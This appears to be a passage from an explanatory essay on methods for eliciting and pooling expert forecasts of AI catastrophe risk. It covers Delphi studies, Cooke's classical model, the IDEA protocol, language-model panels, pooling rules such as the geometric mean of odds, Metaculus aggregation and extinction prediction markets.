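Dalkey also found that groups whose first answers were close together tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak for any single question (a correlation of 0.26). The average error was larger than random scatter would produce, which suggests the students shared some biases. Close agreement is therefore modest evidence of accuracy in the first round and weaker evidence in later rounds, because feedback draws answers together.

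*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews the experiments that followed. Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and lost in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. The review found no consistent evidence that they beat other structured methods. One limitation, according to the review, is that laboratory versions often differ from real Delphi studies in how much participants know and what feedback they get.

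Organisers of a future study on AI could separate learning from conformity by randomly dividing the experts into three groups after the first round. One group would see only the other experts' estimates, another only their reasons, and the third nothing. Any change in the third group would show the effect of thinking again. If the experts who saw only estimates converged as much as those who saw only reasons, the reasons would probably not be the cause of convergence in such studies.

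### Cooke's classical model

Saeri and colleagues gave every answer about a risk the same weight. In 1991 the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out a way to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. His "classical model" mixes the questions of interest with test questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, experts give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

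These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of true values in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* questions, expected shares *p* and actual shares *s*, the organisers calculate

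2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals,

and look up how often a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical yardstick, exceeds the result.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that is higher for narrow ones. If *p* is the probability assigned to an interval and *w* is the share of all plausible answers it covers, the information score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*w*) over the intervals. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

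Suppose Vera and Sam answer ten questions whose answers are percentages between 0 and 100. For simplicity, Vera answers 20, 50 and 80 every time, and Sam answers 40, 50 and 60. The true values are 15, 30, 35, 42, 48, 53, 57, 65, 70 and 75.

| | Vera | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval (ideal: 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
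| Product | 0.155 | 0.0021 |
| Weight | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Sam's ranges are a third as wide as Vera's, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. If Vera then puts the risk of a disaster at 5% and Sam puts it at 40%, equal weights give a combined estimate of 22.5%, while Cooke's weights give about 5.5%. Organisers often also set a minimum calibration score, and Sam would probably fall below it and get no weight.

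Ten questions are too few to justify such a large difference in weight. If two of the true values had been 43 and 58 instead of 35 and 65, Vera's scores would be the same, but Sam's calibration score would rise to 0.10 and his weight to 43%.

### Testing the weights on new questions

Weights based on ten questions will look accurate when tested on those same questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen, who studies decision-making, checked 14 studies by leaving out one test question at a time, setting the weights from the rest and predicting the missing answer. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14, which could easily be due to chance.

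Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against his model. In the example, leaving out the question whose answer was 35 removes one of Sam's misses and raises his weight from about 1% to about 7%. The combined forecast for that question then relies more on Sam, who got it wrong.

Abigail Colson and Cooke published a different test in 2017, using 33 studies. They set the weights from 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about once in a thousand times.

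That result answers Clemen's main complaint, although one of its authors invented the model. On new questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, but they scored better overall because their narrower ranges made the forecasts about twice as informative. That trade may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate of when a dam will leak, but it is less attractive for AI catastrophe, where the main worry is that experts are confidently wrong.

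### A conversation between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, adds a discussion. Experts first answer privately, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. They then compare answers, and a facilitator encourages them to share evidence and explain how they read the question. Finally, they answer again privately, and the organiser combines the second answers. This kind of discussion could quickly have revealed that one expert thought a catastrophe meant $20 billion a year.

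In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a test in which 76 people, in eight groups, forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The combined forecasts almost always beat those of individuals, and both individuals and groups improved after discussion. But every group held a discussion, so we can't tell from this test how much people would have improved just by thinking again.

Dalkey's results are less encouraging. He gave 23 people the usual Delphi feedback on 20 questions and then let them talk in groups of two or three. The feedback made the overall median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion then made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. *The Delphi method*, a chapter in OTexts' forecasting textbook, warns that the loudest person may have too much influence when experts talk between rounds. Having people give their second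 answers privately reduces the pressure to agree in public, but a forceful speaker may already have changed their minds.

### Panels of language models

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) replaced the human experts in a Delphi study with language models. The models estimated how likely individual parts of a safety case were to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The conclusion of the one in this study was that an AI system was not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

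Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of one, in which every component had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in a component that depends on future events, and a full safety case has many more components.

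They prefer models to people here because others can rerun the procedure and inspect the reasoning. That is an advantage over a developer's private judgement about its own product, but a repeatable procedure can still be wrong every time. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably highly correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, a panel of ten models would be only as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Giving the models different professional roles would vary their arguments without giving them different evidence.

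Models can answer thousands of test questions, which busy experts can't, so organisers could measure the models' calibration far more precisely than Vera's or Sam's. The organisers would have to use questions whose answers became known after the models were trained, because the models might otherwise repeat memorised answers.

### Test questions for an event that has never happened

Cooke's model and the search for superforecasters both assume that skill on test questions carries over to the question of interest. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, distinguish this skill from expertise, which an organiser can find on a CV. They sort possible signs of forecasting skill into five groups, roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

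- accuracy on resolved questions
- closeness to other forecasters' answers
- behaviour, such as how often people update their forecasts
- thinking style and reasoning ability
- expertise

Saeri and colleagues chose their panel by expertise, the weakest sign on the list, because comparing 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge. They accept that their experts may be less well calibrated than skilled forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite research suggesting that the skill of the forecasters may matter more for accuracy than how organisers collect or combine the answers. If that holds for AI risk, choosing more skilled forecasters would help more than improving the questionnaire.

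Those people are hard to find. The usual method is to give thousands of forecasters at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months and keep the top 2%. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI. A clear test question would be whether an AI will complete a several-week software project on its own, which is one of the warning signs they suggest watching for. Organisers who don't want to wait could ask about past events whose outcomes the experts haven't seen, such as unpublished safety test results or how long companies took to notice past incidents.

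Many of these questions measure how well people predict what AI can do, rather than what harm it will cause. A 2025 study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but later tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. The experts misjudged when AI would gain this ability, as forecasters in the 2022 tournament had misjudged its progress in mathematics, but that error doesn't show whether the 1.5% estimate is too high or too low.

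Cooke's scores are also a weak test of how well experts judge very small probabilities. They measure how often true values fall outside an expert's 90% range, which should happen about once in ten questions, but superforecasters and AI experts disagree about much smaller probabilities.

Organisers can at least test whether accuracy about AI's capabilities carries over to predicting its near-term harms. They could weight experts by their answers to questions about what AI can do, then check whether those weights beat equal weights at predicting the damage from AI-related incidents the following year. If the weights failed this test, there would be little reason to use them for extinction. Success would be more encouraging, but predicting ordinary incidents is still very different from predicting extinction.

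## How the rule for combining answers changes the result

An organiser who has chosen experts carefully, or weighted them by tested accuracy, still has to combine their answers into one group number. The formula for doing this is called a pooling rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when people roughly agree, but participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely. Of the 163 who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, seven answered exactly 0%. Among the other 156, one in twenty answered below about 0.00009% and one in twenty answered above 37%, which is about 390,000 times as high. The lowest answer above zero was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest was about 92%.

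### A narrow interval around a wide disagreement

The tournament's organisers nevertheless reported fairly narrow 95% confidence intervals around their medians. This can happen because, when *n* answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the interval runs only from roughly the answer at position *n*/2 − √*n* to the one at *n*/2 + √*n*. Each respondent has an even chance of falling below the median of the wider population, so the number who do varies like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses. That number has a standard deviation of √*n*/2, and a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either side of the middle.

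For 80 superforecasters, the interval runs from about the 31st-lowest answer to the 50th. It would be no wider if the 30 people below it had all said one in a trillion and the 30 above it had all said 99%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that rounding narrows the interval further. If the 20 people in the middle all answer 1%, both ends of the interval are 1%.

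### One set of answers, several results

Besides the mean and the median, organisers can use the geometric mean of odds, which combines *n* answers in three steps:

- Convert each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*).
- Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root, which gives *G*.
- Convert back to a probability, *G*/(1 + *G*).

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. An organiser can then extremise the pooled figure, which means pushing it away from 50%, by raising *G* to a power *d* greater than 1.

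Suppose five people answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. Their odds multiply to about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the fifth root of that is 0.0032.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers | 9.2% | 1% | 0.32% |
| Without the lowest | 11.5% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Without the highest | 1.5% | 0.55% | 0.085% |
| Lowest answer a thousand times lower | 9.2% | 1% | 0.081% |
| Lowest answer exactly 0% | 9.2% | 1% | 0% |

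Extremising the 0.32% with a power of 1.5 would reduce it to 0.018%, about one five-hundredth of the mean.

The tournament's own data show a similar pattern. One analyst converted each of the 156 answers above zero into a constant yearly risk from 2023 to 2100. The mean was 0.12% a year, or about 8.9% over the whole period. The median was 0.013% a year, or about 1.0% in total, and the geometric mean of odds was 0.0055% a year, or about 0.43% in total. Combining the original answers without this conversion would lower the mean but leave the median almost unchanged, because only the median is unaffected by a switch from yearly to total risk.

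The mean yearly risk was about nine times the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean (16.2%) was about three times the median (5%), and among safety leaders in February 2026, the mean (34%) was 1.4 times the median (25%). The choice between mean and median therefore also affects comparisons between groups.

### The case for the mean

The mean is the right rule if one respondent has the correct model of the risk, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which respondent that is. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument. The mean also suits decisions in which the stakes are proportional to the probability. If each of the five people above is equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is about 740 million. The geometric mean of odds would give 26 million, mostly because one person is extremely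 confident that there is no danger.

The mean also keeps the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean for each outcome is 33.3%, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% each, or about 97% in total. An organiser could rescale the figures, but then the estimate for extinction would depend on whether the survey had also asked about the other outcomes.

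Its weakness is that a few high answers can produce most of the result. In the example, the person who said 40% contributes eight of the 9.2 percentage points. A reader of the post imagined asking ten people the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one, who is badly confused, says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1%. Another reader replied with a case where the same numbers should lead to the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says 1 in 10.

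No formula can distinguish these cases using only the ten numbers. In a dispute about AI, sceptics may see the person who answered 40% as the confused lottery player, while worried experts may see them as someone who has looked up the sequence.

### The case for the geometric mean, and for the median

Anyone who favours the geometric mean of odds has to believe that extreme answers usually reflect more information. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who followed the same events but each stopped at a random moment. Those who had seen more tended to give more extreme answers, so the geometric mean of odds, which gives such answers more influence, beat averaging the probabilities.

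Another advantage of this rule is that if news doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too. The organiser gets the same result by updating the pooled odds as by pooling everyone's updated odds. With the mean, doubling the odds of the five people in the example would raise the pooled odds by only 57%.

But it makes the group's figure very sensitive to low answers, and according to the post, one unreliable source can move that figure without limit. A forecaster who enters 0.0001% may have studied the subject for months or may just mean "very unlikely", as many members of the public seemed to when the institute asked them for a "1 in X" chance. The formula counts the answer as strong evidence of safety in either case.

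The problem is clearest with answers of zero, because a single one reduces the pooled figure to 0%. The analyst of the tournament data left out all seven zeros, six of which came from superforecasters, because nobody can be infinitely confident. That is reasonable, but it removes the most sceptical people from the estimate. The seven never said how small a probability they meant. Replacing each zero with one in a million would lower the result from 0.43% to about 0.3%, and replacing it with one in a quadrillion would lower it to about 0.12%.

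The median avoids all this, because a zero counts only as an answer below the middle. It is a good choice when an organiser suspects that some people have misread the question, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers lie from the middle.

### What resolved questions show

Researchers can test pooling rules on questions with known answers. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and extremising improved it further. A later comparison used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier scores below use a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. They are half the size of scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

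| Rule | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped about twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean. The extremised scores look somewhat better than they should, because the analyst chose the power after seeing the outcomes. Another analyst argued that extremising had worked on Metaculus because its users used to be underconfident. When he chose the power using only earlier questions, extremising gave almost no advantage on the last 200 or so.

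These tests are a weak guide to combining forecasts of extinction. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved as "yes". When all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points. The script behind the comparison also used forecasts from 1% to 99%, so the comparison doesn't cover answers like 0.0001%, where the rules differ most.

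A test on rare events would help only to a degree. Suppose five forecasters give the answers in the example to each of 100 unrelated questions, and none of the events happens. That result would occur less than once in 10,000 tests if the true chance of each event were 9.2% (the mean), 37% of the time if it were 1% (the median), and 72% of the time if it were 0.32% (the geometric mean). It would therefore discredit the mean, but favour the geometric mean over the median by only 2 to 1. It would also show only which rule suits those forecasters on those subjects, and people may have quite different reasons for giving a tiny probability to extinction.

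### When extremising counts the same evidence twice

The argument for extremising is that people may hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two investigators start at 50%, study separate evidence and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1. Their combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, so the combined answer should be 10%, lower than either investigator's answer. But if both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer should be 50%.

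More generally, let *b* be the log odds everyone starts from, and *m* the average of their log odds afterwards. If *n* people have independent evidence, the combined log odds should be *b* + *n*(*m* − *b*), which is *n* times as far from *b* as *m* is. If they have all read the same sources, the combined log odds should be *m*, and any extremising is a mistake. For example, five people who start at 50% and fall to 25% after reading the same report share one piece of evidence. Extremising with a power of 1.73 would turn their 25% into 13%, as if they had read more than one report.

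People who estimate AI risk share a lot of reading. Everyone in the tournament received notes with the same seven earlier estimates, and some borrowed Carlsmith's chain of steps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) partly supports extremising, because in its model a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve an average than to worsen it when forecasters hold different amounts of information. This result does not support a push as large as a power of 1.5 or 2.5.

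The usual method can also push an average in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters' average estimate for tomorrow is 30%, they have seen signs of rain, so the estimate should move up, away from 20%. The usual method would instead move it towards zero because it is below 50%.

Nobody knows the equivalent of that 20% for extinction from AI, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies a power of 1.5 to the 0.32% from the worked example.

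| Assumed starting point | Extremised result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.018% |
| 5% | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% |

Someone who thinks that species almost never die out in a given century could choose the last row. The operation that makes the risk look negligible in the first row would then make it look serious. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) has a related result for estimates of quantities. If each extra expert adds less new information than the last, extremising does substantially better than averaging when the organiser knows the starting point. No method can do so when the organiser knows only the forecasts.

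### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The forecasting platform Metaculus also uses a pooling rule. It keeps each person's latest forecast, sorts these from oldest to newest and takes a weighted median. The *n*th forecast has a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*, so on a question with 400 forecasters, the most recent 26 have about half of the total weight.

Giving recent forecasts more weight works well for an election, where last week's forecast may be out of date. For extinction by 2100, a few dozen people who visit after an alarming news story can change the combined estimate a lot, even if the other 370 forecasters have seen the story and not changed their minds. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that people don't renew, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is seven and a half years for a question open for 75.

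When a question opens, the site hides the crowd's combined forecast for a while so that the first few forecasts don't sway later ones. After that, people can see it before they answer, unless they have hidden it in their settings. Most forecasts on a long-running question are therefore not independent, which is another reason not to extremise them.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a combined forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. On questions resolved in 2021, it scored 0.107 and the simpler one scored 0.108, so the weighting barely improved accuracy. Neither score is much evidence of accuracy on distant events. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions for which the site's forecasts from five years before the outcome could be scored.

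Without such a record, people may judge a pooled figure by whether it looks sensible. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the results of a 2008 conference survey more reasonable than those of Metaculus or the tournament, though out of date. Anyone who judges this way is mostly relying on their own opinion. One commenter on the tournament noticed that several forecasters with strong recent records, including Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he shared those forecasters' view.

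### Why a market can't price extinction

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Suppose each trader bets to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. At price *q*, a trader with wealth *w* and belief *p* wants to hold *w*(*p* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)) shares, where a negative number means betting against the event. Bets for and against must balance, so *q* settles at the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the five people in the example had equal wealth, the price would be 9.2 cents. If the person who said 1% had as much wealth as the other four combined, the price would be 6.1 cents.

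The calculation fails for extinction, because a winning share pays out when nobody is left to spend the money. The share is worth nothing to a buyer, whether they put the risk at 40% or 0.0001%, unless they can sell it to someone else before extinction happens.

That suggests a price of zero, but interest rates can hold the price up. Suppose a share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by the end of 2100 trades at 5 cents at the end of 2026. A trader who thinks that is too high can spend 95 cents on a share that pays $1 if humanity survives. Over 74 years, that is a return of 0.07% a year, while the same 95 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to about $17. Few people would make that trade, so the price could stay at 5 cents even if every trader thought the risk was far lower. Paying interest on the money in the market would solve this problem, but winnings from a bet on extinction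 would still be worthless.

Two people can avoid the second problem if one pays the other in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person returns $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. If both could otherwise earn 3% a year, the worried person gains on average only if they put the chance of extinction within ten years above about 33%. Someone who accepts the bet is therefore answering a threshold question, but someone might refuse it just because they doubt they will have $200 to spare.

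Interest rates could in principle reflect an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A lender who would accept 3% in a safe world should want about 4.04% if there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be around to repay the loan (1.03/0.99 = 1.0404). But the tournament's median works out at 0.013% a year, which would add only about 0.013 percentage points, too little to separate from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and expected growth. AI could also raise interest rates by making people expect to be richer, so a rise would not necessarily mean that people fear a catastrophe.

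Self-resolving markets pay traders according to a later price or a later trader's forecast, without waiting for the event. Traders can collect their winnings while they are alive, and organisers can close the market within weeks. But a share's value to a trader then depends on what they expect others to forecast. If everyone privately believes the probability is 2% but expects the final price to be 10 cents, anyone who sees a price of 5 cents should buy, and the price will rise to 10 cents. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, and public trading makes it worse because traders can use the current price to guess the final one.

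### What to publish beside the headline number

The most useful thing to publish is the full list of anonymous answers, because readers can then apply any pooling rule. If privacy prevents that, organisers can give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles along with the mean. A median alone is consistent with a wide range of means. In June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Their mean could be anywhere from about 5%, if half said zero and the rest said 10%, to about 55%, if half said 10% and the rest were certain of catastrophe.

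Organisers should also report the exact question, the survey dates, the number of respondents, and whether respondents could see other estimates before answering. They should choose the pooling rule before looking at the answers, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the result they prefer. If they give a confidence interval, they should explain what it measures.

A short version for the tournament's AI question could read: "Between June and October 2022, 163 superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Seven said zero. Of the rest, half said less than about 1%, one in twenty said less than 0.00009% and one in twenty said more than 37%."
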